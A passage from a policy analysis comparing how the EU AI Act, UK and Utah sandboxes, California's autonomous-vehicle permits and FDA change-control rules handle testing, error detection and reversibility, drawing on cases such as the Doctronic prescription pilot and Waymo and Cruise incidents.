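This arrangement may change, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of medical device law that would put more software in the lower classes. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that new classification rules for software could change which products need a notified body, and therefore which are high-risk under the AI Act. The proposal would also move medical devices to the part of Annex I that now covers machinery, so the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. The 2026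 amendment did not move medical devices within Annex I.

### Fixed lists and case-by-case tests

The strongest argument for a fixed list is legal certainty. A company can find out whether it needs to comply before it spends money on development, and the answer is the same in every EU country. Regulators also don't need reliable figures on reversibility for every product. When applicants score themselves, as in Canada, those who don't know how reversible the effects are can get the best score.

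Providers can also try to manipulate a list by describing a product's purpose selectively. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider can't rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its marketing promotes them. It also can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission would assess the modules together.

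Uses that the drafters left out are a harder problem for lists. The EU's list includes credit scoring of individuals, but the European Commission treats credit assessment of companies as outside it, even when the lender also assesses the owner who backs the loan. Yet a wrong refusal could close a business for good, while an individual with a wrong score might only wait a week for a loan.

Ballot counting is another example. The draft leaves out software that only recognises and tallies ballots, because its purpose is not to influence an election. A test based on reversibility would depend on whether officials keep the paper ballots, check a sample and can order a recount before the winner takes office. Those safeguards make a counting error easy to find and correct, when it could otherwise leave the wrong candidate in office for years.

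Other countries also use lists but treat reversibility differently. Brazil's Bill 2338, as introduced in the Senate in 2023, let the responsible authority add a system to the high-risk list solely because its harmful results could be irreversible or difficult to reverse. The bill had no exclusion like the EU's, which removes most of the reversibility criterion's effect. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines high-impact AI by its field of use and its significant effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The definition does not mention reversibility.

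A legislature can combine the two approaches, using a list to decide who needs permission and a test of the individual system to set the terms. The EU already requires a risk analysis for every system on its list. If Article 9 also required evidence of detection time and reversibility, the welfare agency's supplier would still know from the list that it had to comply, but it would also have to show how soon caseworkers find wrong refusals and how many they can correct.

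## Regulatory sandboxes and supervised real-world tests

The EU's list classifies a system before anyone has used it, but some faults appear only in use. Regulators have two main ways to let firms look for these faults before release. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a firm develops or tests a system under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. Real-world testing is the temporary use of a system on real people or in real settings before the provider puts it on the market. It can happen inside or outside a sandbox.

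The AI Act exempts research and testing before release (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but not real-world tests. A supplier can therefore test its benefits software on old claims without asking for permission. The supplier needs a sandbox or the separate procedure in Article 60 to test the software on current claimants before release.

### A supplier's route through an EU sandbox

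Articles 57 to 59 of the Act govern sandboxes. If the supplier of the welfare agency's software applies to join one, its national authority must answer within three months. If the authority accepts, they agree a plan for what the supplier will develop and test, and for how long. The plan must now also cover any real-world test, according to the recitals of the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

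During the project, officials explain how to meet the duties for high-risk systems, help identify risks and check whether the safeguards work. The supplier must reduce any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that emerges. If it can't, the authority can suspend the testing or end the supplier's participation.

Article 59 lets a participant reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves certain public interests, including better public services. This processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data is used. For instance, the supplier could train its software on old claims but could not use the results to reopen those claims.

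A supplier that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for infringements during the project. It still has to compensate anyone it harms.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The report is evidence of compliance, and notified bodies and market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, must take it positively into account. Before release, the supplier must still complete the normal conformity assessment, which it carries out itself for benefits software. The authority can publish the report only if the supplier agrees, so a welfare agency in another country may never learn about problems found in the trial, such as caseworkers taking six months to notice a fault.

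The plan is a natural place to address detection time and reversibility, although Article 57 mentions neither. An authority could limit the supplier to 100 claims a day until caseworkers had shown that they find wrong refusals within a week. Few other parts of the Act let an official negotiate terms for one system in this way.

Every member state must have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update* reports that the 2026 amendment moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027 because national authorities needed more time to prepare. The amendment also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, run an EU-level sandbox for systems it supervises, with priority for smaller firms.

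Spain started early, creating a pilot sandbox by government decree in November 2023 and selecting 12 high-risk systems in April 2025. In December 2025 the Spanish AI supervisory agency published 16 guides based on the work. The guides help other firms interpret the high-risk duties, but they do not record how often the 12 systems went wrong or who noticed. Denmark opened a sandbox in 2024 that focused at first on data protection law.

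### Tests outside a sandbox

A provider that doesn't want a sandbox, or can't get into one, can test under Article 60. The original text, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* page, sets eleven conditions, (a) to (k). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* shows that the amendment extended the procedure beyond listed uses to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

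The provider first writes a plan covering the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring, and submits it to the market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the test counts as approved, even if no one there has read the plan. National law can rule out this approval by silence.

A test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Errors in the welfare software take 200 days to surface, so a six-month test would end before any came to light. With the extension, the supplier would learn about errors from roughly the first 165 days.

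Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. If asking for consent would make a law enforcement test impossible, the provider can skip it, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved. Requiring consent can bias the results, because claimants who volunteer may have simpler cases than those who refuse. The error rate in the test would then be lower than the rate across all claimants.

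Qualified people must oversee the test. If they identify a serious incident, the provider must report it and immediately reduce the risk, or else suspend or end the test. The provider must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if it ends the test for this reason. Authorities can inspect without warning.

Under condition (k), a provider may run the test only if the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded".

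The condition covers the system's outputs but doesn't mention their consequences. The agency can reverse a refusal with a new letter even after the claimant has lost their flat. An authority could reasonably argue that such a late reversal is not effective, but the text is unclear on this. The condition also doesn't require anyone to look for errors, and staff can't reverse a refusal that they don't know is wrong.

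The surest way to comply is to let caseworkers decide every claim as usual and send the software's answers only to the researchers. Nobody then has to reverse anything, but the test can't show whether caseworkers would rely on the software too much. As a compromise, the agency could show caseworkers the software's answer and hold each refusal for 14 days while a second official checks it. The agency would see how caseworkers use the software and could still cancel a refusal before it took effect.

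After release, the rule is softer. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A test on perhaps 5% of claims therefore faces a stricter condition than the years of full use that may follow. Providers also have little reason to request a test before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, since until then they can release the same software without meeting those duties.

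### Cars, aircraft and machinery

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products covered by Section B of Annex I. These products include cars, aircraft, trains and, since the amendment, machinery. Most of the requirements for them are in sector laws rather than the AI Act. Article 60a has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*.

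A country that wants such tests must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The framework must require a testing plan that the provider and the authority both agree on, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. It must also include conditions (d) to (j) of Article 60(4), such as consent, the time limit and qualified oversight, but it need not include condition (k). The wording is the same in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60a* and on the *Article 60a* page on euaiact.com, which its publisher checked against the EU's official consolidated text.

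| | Sandbox (Article 57) | Test outside a sandbox (Article 60) | Section B products (Article 60a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Agreed with the authority | Approved by the authority, or by its silence after 30 days | Agreed with the authority |
| Time limit | Set for each project | Six months, plus six | Six months, plus six |
| Consent | Part of the safeguards agreed for the test | Required, with an exception for law enforcement | Required, with the same exception |
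| Outputs must be reversible | No fixed rule | Yes | No |

The legislators gave no reason for leaving out (k). Recital 27 of the European Union's regulation explains that sector laws will include matching AI requirements in due course, and that countries must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not mention reversibility.

An obvious explanation is that nobody can undo a physical action. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres a second, so if a safety driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a wrong steering decision, the car has already gone about 21 metres. If it has hit someone by then, correcting the steering can't undo the injury.

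But some physical systems could meet condition (k). A carmaker can run its software in a car that a human drives and record what the software would have done. A safety driver can also override many slow or minor decisions, such as a wrong choice of lane on an empty road. The condition would have pushed manufacturers to start with these tests.

Whether a system acts physically also does little to explain why the two sections are treated differently. Lifts and surgical robots physically move or cut people, yet both are in Section A, where (k) applies to tests under Article 60.

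The omission matters more because only the subjects of a test give consent, and the Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test. A passenger in a test car clearly participates, but a cyclist in the next lane probably doesn't, and can't withdraw either. The cyclist's protection depends on the sector's own rules, such as the permits that road authorities issue for automated vehicles, and on whatever else the national framework requires. Article 60a sets only the minimum contents of a framework, so a country could add its own conditions, such as requiring that the vehicle can stop safely whenever the software fails.

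### Britain's three approaches

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its regulators have built separate schemes. The Financial Conduct Authority has run a general sandbox for financial firms since 2016. In 2025 it started AI Live Testing for firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The firms get technical and regulatory advice but must still follow the authority's rules.

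The medicines regulator's AI Airlock covers AI medical devices. The regulator chose five technologies for a pilot in December 2024 and seven for a second phase in 2025. Companies work with the regulator on a difficult question about evidence, using both simulations and real settings, and must still obtain normal approval to sell the product. One technology in the pilot monitors other AI tools in hospitals for declining performance, which could allow problems to be detected sooner after release.

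The AI Growth Lab, which the government proposed in October 2025, would go further than the other two schemes, which help firms with existing rules. Ministers could temporarily change or suspend specific rules while supervised firms tested AI products, and a successful change could become permanent. Utah already exempts companies from some rules.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree not to enforce a state rule against one company for a limited time, if the regulator responsible for the profession consents. Its best-known agreement is with Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) bears signatures from October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

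A patient proves their identity and sends a photo of the prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug still works. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, refuse, or pass the case to a doctor. Doctors' review of its decisions becomes lighter over three phases.

| Phase | Cases in the signed agreement | Doctors' review |
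|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The system therefore acts without prior approval from phase 2 onwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI* gives the number of drugs on the list as 191, so the original threshold of 250 patients was low, at 1.3 patients per drug. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 22% chance of appearing among 250 patients.

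The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later changed the rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is a better gate because a good record with allergy tablets no longer counts toward moving blood thinners to phase 2.

#### Which drugs the system can renew

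The agreement excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes of dose. Medical Economics (2026) reported that it also excludes higher-risk drugs and those that need regular laboratory monitoring, but the signed list of permitted drugs includes apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally adjust using blood tests. The agreement also requires the system to ask whether patients have had the appropriate tests. The office has since removed flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence.

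The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that, as a general rule, it is more reluctant to allow a clinical test when the damage from a mistake could be more severe and harder to reverse. Few regulators state this principle so directly. But the Doctronic agreement does not grade drugs by reversibility, and it applies the same three phases to a vitamin and a blood thinner.

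Refusing renewals can also cause permanent harm. Medical Economics quotes the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and faces a higher risk of stroke. A gate based only on wrong approvals would miss this harm.

#### How long an error could stay hidden

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The concern is how long a problem takes to detect, since each renewal may look correct by itself while the treatment slowly becomes wrong.

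The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician. It is less clear how the system would detect a problem the patient doesn't know about, such as an abnormal blood test in a hospital's files. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. Later slides for the board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list better requirements on records and continuity of care among the pilot's improvements.

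Phase 3 would make errors harder to find. Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals a month and 1% are wrong. A 5% sample contains 50 renewals and has a 39% chance of including at least one of the 10 errors. On average, reviewers would need about two and a half months to find the first error, even if they recognised every one they saw. By then a patient with a 30-day supply would have finished the pills. Pharmacists and patients may notice an error sooner, but the agreement sets no target for detection time.

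The agreement sets no deadline for the phase 2 reviews either. A same-day review could stop a patient collecting the wrong medicine, while one a month later could only prevent the next renewal.

#### Results and newer pilots

By about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the system and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic's analysis rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

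According to the undated slides, clinicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other, and the system tended to be too cautious. In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every renewal and the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The results so far therefore apply to a system in which a doctor reviews every decision. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and continuing past that date required an extension from the office.

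The signed Doctronic agreement names measures such as the rate of agreement with doctors but sets no pass marks. Newer agreements include them. For Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

A third company, Nolla Health, has permission for its AI system to issue first prescriptions for mild and moderate acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve each prescription in advance. For the next 500, prescriptions are reviewed daily after they are issued, and after that a sample is reviewed weekly. The system can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, and the state excludes pregnant patients. These limits remove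 many of the cases in which an error could do lasting damage.

Unlike the Doctronic agreement, pilots of this kind also have a rule for severe adverse events and critical system failures. The company must tell the state within 24 hours, and the system immediately returns to full review by doctors. This return doesn't require a committee decision, but the rule doesn't cover harm that nobody has noticed.

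### What evaluations have measured

The best-known studies of sandboxes measure business success in finance. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli et al., 2020), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, found that firms entering the British financial sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not enter. This is good evidence that sandboxes help young companies find investors, but it does not show whether customers suffered fewer errors.

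The Financial Conduct Authority's own 2017 review reported that about 90% of firms in the first group continued towards a wider launch. This may be because the authority chose good firms and the tests improved them, or because hardly any firm fails the tests. Only a list of the faults the tests found could distinguish between these explanations.

Utah's measures are closer to measuring safety. Doctronic must report complaints and any adverse health outcomes it learns of, as well as how often doctors agree with it. But agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a doctor who sees only the system's summary can miss the same fact the system missed. Nolla Health says clinicians agree with more than 96% of its recommendations. If they disagreed with 4%, that would affect 20 of the 500 patients in its second stage, and the percentage does not show whether those disagreements were about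 a slightly stronger cream or a missed skin cancer.

A more useful evaluation would measure how many faults pre-trial testing missed, how many days each took to find, and what share staff corrected. It would also follow similar patients whose renewals are handled by doctors, since doctors make mistakes too. The Doctronic agreement doesn't specify such a comparison group, but its reports could still include the dates when errors occurred and were discovered, with little extra work.

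### Are sandboxes deregulation?

Critics of sandboxes argue that a temporary exemption amounts to deregulation. Utah's medical board objected that the state had consulted it only after launching the programme, and it warned against letting AI or financial motives override patient safety. ABC News reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the day after the board's letter, declined to suspend the pilot. Officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed it before launch, that a doctor still checked every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the agreement at any time. They denied any financial interest and described the pilot as a controlled test that would give the legislature evidence. The office has since begun meeting regularly with a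 working group from the board, and it now plans for approved outside evaluators to vet new proposals.

The charge does not fit an EU sandbox well, because a participant that follows the agreed plan escapes fines but must still meet its duties and undergo the conformity assessment. It fits Utah better, since the state has agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules. The officials' strongest answer, that a doctor reviews everything, justifies phase 1 but not phase 3, where most renewals would reach patients without a doctor seeing them. To justify phase 3, the state needs results from the first two phases and pass marks strict enough that a system could fail.

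Cancelling the agreement would not undo the effects of earlier renewals. Patients keep their right to sue, and the state's newer terms require companies to insure themselves or carry malpractice cover for AI errors. Such compensation repairs some harm if the patient discovers what went wrong.

State officials can't waive federal law either. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration. Doctronic's executives would not tell ABC News whether they had sought the agency's permission. The Utah office says its agreements don't affect federal authority, but a company with state permission may still lack a federal approval it needs.

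The length of an exemption is a fair test of whether its purpose is learning. Utah allows 12 months and up to two 12-month extensions, so a pilot can last at most three years. The proposed federal SANDBOX Act would allow waivers of up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A regulator might need three years to discover slow harms from long-term medication. After ten years, patients and companies would depend on the service, and ending the experiment would be far harder than declining to start it.

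## Staged permits for automated vehicles

The EU's Article 60a leaves most details of vehicle testing to national frameworks. California has issued permits for automated cars since 2014, and its staged system is now one of the most detailed. A company must test its cars with a driver, then without one, before offering them to the public.

### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules in April 2026. The distances in the table come from the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

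| Permit | Test miles needed first, cars | Test miles needed first, heavy trucks | Main operating limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None | None | A test driver must be ready to take over |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver | Approved conditions only, with remote support |
| Public deployment without a driver | Another 50,000 without a driver | Another 500,000 without a driver | Approved roads, areas, speeds and hours, with remote support |

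California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires makers of low-speed vehicles to drive only 10,000 miles before deployment. Of the 500,000 miles that truck companies must drive at each stage, up to 400,000 can be in other states if the companies submit the same reports. In August, Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak had received the first truck testing permits, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

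Besides evidence of mileage, a company must submit a safety case, a document that explains how the vehicle works and gives evidence that it is safe. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, the safety case must cover at least 14 areas. Before deploying a driverless car, the company also reports its collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles from the previous 12 months. The DMV then decides whether the system poses an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury, a term the rules do not define.

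The permit covers only the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, places, weather and other conditions in which the company designed it to drive. The company must certify that the car cannot drive itself outside those conditions. It must also direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. It needs separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

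A deployment permit has no expiry date, but a company needs approval for any of seven changes, such as operating in a new area, on a new type of road or on different days or hours. For a car, each application requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. A company can expand its fleet or replace its driving software without a new application, because neither change is among the seven.

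### Britain and Germany

Unlike California, which counts miles driven, Britain relies on a legal standard in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Ministers can authorise a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally, and the safety principles they issue must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is also harder to test, because nobody publishes a crash rate for careful and competent drivers.

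The company behind an authorised vehicle takes legal responsibility for how it drives. If nobody on board can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. A separate permit for passenger services lasts at most five years. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold or falsify certain safety information, with heavier penalties when someone dies or is seriously injured. The government planned passenger pilots from spring 2026 and the full system in the second half of 2027.

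A 2021 German law requires two approvals for automated vehicles. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law approves the area where it will operate. A person called the technical supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely. The law sets no minimum test mileage.

### Why some errors take so long to see

A company usually learns of a crash within minutes, because passengers call and the car's sensors record the impact. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report the most serious crashes of automated vehicles within five days and many minor ones monthly. A company can take longer to learn of a traffic violation that hurts nobody. Since July 2026, California police who see a violation have been able to send the company a notice, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

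A slightly raised death rate is much harder to detect. Each death may look like an ordinary accident, and the excess appears only when someone compares the total with the number human drivers would have caused over the same distance.

The rule of three estimates how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that its death rate is below a given level. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* equals ln 20, or about 3. So after *n* miles without a death, the upper 95% confidence bound on the fleet's death rate is about 3/*n*.

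NHTSA has recently estimated the US rate at about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The next table compares this rate with the bound after various distances.

| Miles without a death | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Multiple of the US rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (one California stage, cars) | 6,000 | About 5,500 |
| 500,000 (one California stage, trucks) | 600 | About 550 |
| 127 million | 2.4 | About 2 |
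| 273 million | 1.1 | 1 |

California's 50,000 test miles therefore provide almost no information about deaths. They are also too few to establish an ordinary crash rate, because American drivers have only about two police-reported crashes per million miles, or 0.1 per 50,000. A test of that length can expose frequent faults, such as repeatedly stopping in junctions, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case for rare ones.

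Even 273 million miles without a death would only rule out a death rate higher than that of human drivers. A fleet with a death rate 20% above the human rate would cause about 198 deaths over 15 billion miles, compared with about 165 for human drivers. Such totals vary by about 13 in either direction by chance, so the difference would usually stand out. Over 1.5 billion miles, a 20% difference would usually be too small to distinguish from chance.

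### Waymo's record

Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, runs the largest American robotaxi fleet. Its published safety data covered 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025, and the fleet has grown since. A June 2026 recall covered 3,871 cars. If that many cars each drive 150 miles a day, they add about 4 million miles a week, so Waymo has probably passed 273 million miles.

The rule of three applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and by September 2025 at least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then struck him. With two deaths, the upper bound on the death rate rises from 3/*n* to 6.3/*n*, or 5 deaths per 100 million miles after 127 million miles. An analyst could leave out both deaths because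 Waymo's driving apparently did not cause them, but would then have to leave out similar deaths from the human rate.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger than the evidence on deaths because Americans suffer about 60 traffic injuries for every death. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. These are the company's own comparisons, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

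The results may not carry over to freeways. Waymo began opening freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), so its earlier record comes mainly from slower streets. The rule of three also assumes a constant death rate, but a new software version can change the rate suddenly, making the miles driven by older versions weaker evidence.

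### What Cruise did not report

The suspension of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows how an error can stay hidden from a regulator even when the crash is public knowledge. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said that the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop and that nobody from the company mentioned the second movement. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that staff had tried to play the full video, that connection problems may have interrupted it, and that staff had not described the dragging aloud.

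The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing unsafe driving and misrepresentation. Until then, Cruise had kept permission to run the same software without a driver. The suspension still allowed the company to test with a driver.

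In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

California's 2026 rules give the DMV more ways to investigate incidents. Companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles and collisions, depending on the permit, and the DMV can suspend a permit if a company does not answer its questions. It can also immediately suspend the permit of a company that misrepresents safety information, as it did with Cruise.

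The deployment rules require each car to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision but still set no minimum for the period afterwards, which is when the Cruise car dragged the woman.

The state also replaced its reports on disengagements, the occasions when a test driver or the system ended automated driving, with reports on system failures. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* notes that stakeholders wanted this change to avoid counting routine events unrelated to safety. The new figures should contain less noise, but they may miss cases where a car misreads a row of traffic cones while all its equipment works normally.

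### Two software recalls

Recalls of automated vehicles are often software updates, but finding the right fix can still take weeks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates for a fault that let Waymo cars drive at speed into freeway construction zones.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car passes closure signs and enters a construction zone in Phoenix |
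| 19 April | Five similar events |
| 20 April | Waymo begins a review and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates all the affected cars |

The repair took 79 days from the first event, or 42 from the Bay Area events. But Waymo stopped the risk within a day of the Bay Area events because it owns every car and could keep the fleet off freeways while engineers looked for the cause.

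The repair did not fully solve the problem. On 5 November, 129 days after Waymo finished the update, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A Waymo spokesperson said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard", as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports. The DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market, including those outside the DMV's authority, but continued freeway tests with drivers.

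In effect, freeway driving in California returned to the first stage while rides on other streets continued. This restriction is more precise than suspending the whole permit. For it to end, Waymo must show that its cars reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not announced a timetable.

An earlier recall shows that updates can also introduce faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes software that Waymo released in August 2025 and deployed widely in mid-September. The update changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking traffic, and they drove on while the bus still had its stop sign out.

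Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. Police issued 12 citations, and no collisions occurred. Waymo decided on a formal recall only on 2 December, after every car had the new software, so anyone relying on recall notices would have learned of the problem too late to act on it.

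### Do the stages follow reversibility?

California's rules reflect reversibility indirectly, without asking applicants how far they could undo the effects of an error. A test driver can correct a bad decision before it hurts anyone. The required mileage also rises with the damage a crash could do, from 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles to 50,000 for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

Once there is no driver in the car, the main protection is the DMV's power to limit exposure by restricting a company's fleet size, operating areas, hours and weather conditions. A smaller fleet causes fewer injuries but doesn't make them any more reversible, even if the company restores an earlier version of its software overnight.

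A speed limit also reduces the share of errors that cause permanent harm. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that a pedestrian's average risk of death is 10% at an impact speed of 23 mph and 25% at 32 mph. A company can raise its cars' top speed by up to 15 mph without a new application if it makes none of the other six changes that require one. A rule based on reversibility would allow a smaller increase on streets with pedestrians.

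Such a rule would also cover major software updates, but waiting for approval would delay repairs as well as faulty updates. 100 cars driving 150 miles a day each could cover another 25,000 miles in less than two days, but the DMV has 30 business days just to decide whether an application is complete. A better approach would let the company repair a known fault at once but require it to release other major changes to a small part of the fleet first. If Waymo had kept its August 2025 software in 100 cars for longer, it might have found the school bus fault before releasing the software to the other cars.

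### The lives that delay could cost

Developers argue that slow permitting leads to more deaths because human drivers keep crashing while safer automated vehicles await approval. The best-known version of this argument is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Groves. In most of the scenarios they modelled, allowing automated cars onto the road when they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

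Delaying today's fleets would cause few additional deaths. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars drive about 200 million miles a year. Average drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer, halting the whole fleet for six months would lead to about one additional death. The argument that delay causes deaths depends mainly on future scale. If automated cars drove 1% of all US miles, about 33 billion a year, the same delay would lead to about 145 additional deaths.

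These estimates hold only if deaths fall about as much as injuries have and the cars replace average drivers rather than buses or careful drivers. A delay today must also postpone wide use later, which is less likely if the company uses the time to fix a fault that would otherwise lead to a longer suspension. Safety must not decline as the fleet grows, though one bad update can affect thousands of cars at once.

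The argument is strongest against suspending an entire service over a local fault. It is weaker against the November freeway restriction, because Waymo can still carry passengers on other streets and human drivers have a lower death rate per mile on freeways than on most other roads.

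## Controls on medical software updates and automated trading

California lets a robotaxi company replace its driving software without a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is stricter with medical devices, whose manufacturers generally need new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise planned changes in advance.

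Automated trading moves too fast for an official to approve each step, so financial regulators require brokers' systems to check every order against built-in limits before it reaches the market.

### Three routes to the American market

| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A comparable device is already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device |
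| De Novo classification | No comparable device exists, and the risk is low to moderate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under the controls for its class |
| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for that device |

The American review route for a medical device depends on the risk of harm and on whether a comparable device exists. Unlike the EU's Rule 11, the American device classes do not use irreversible harm as a separate criterion.

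According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved device generally requires a supplement to its approval. The manufacturer does not need one if the device remains safe and effective and the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised. Healthcare Dive reported that by December 2024 the FDA had authorised such plans on all three premarket review routes.

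### What a change plan contains

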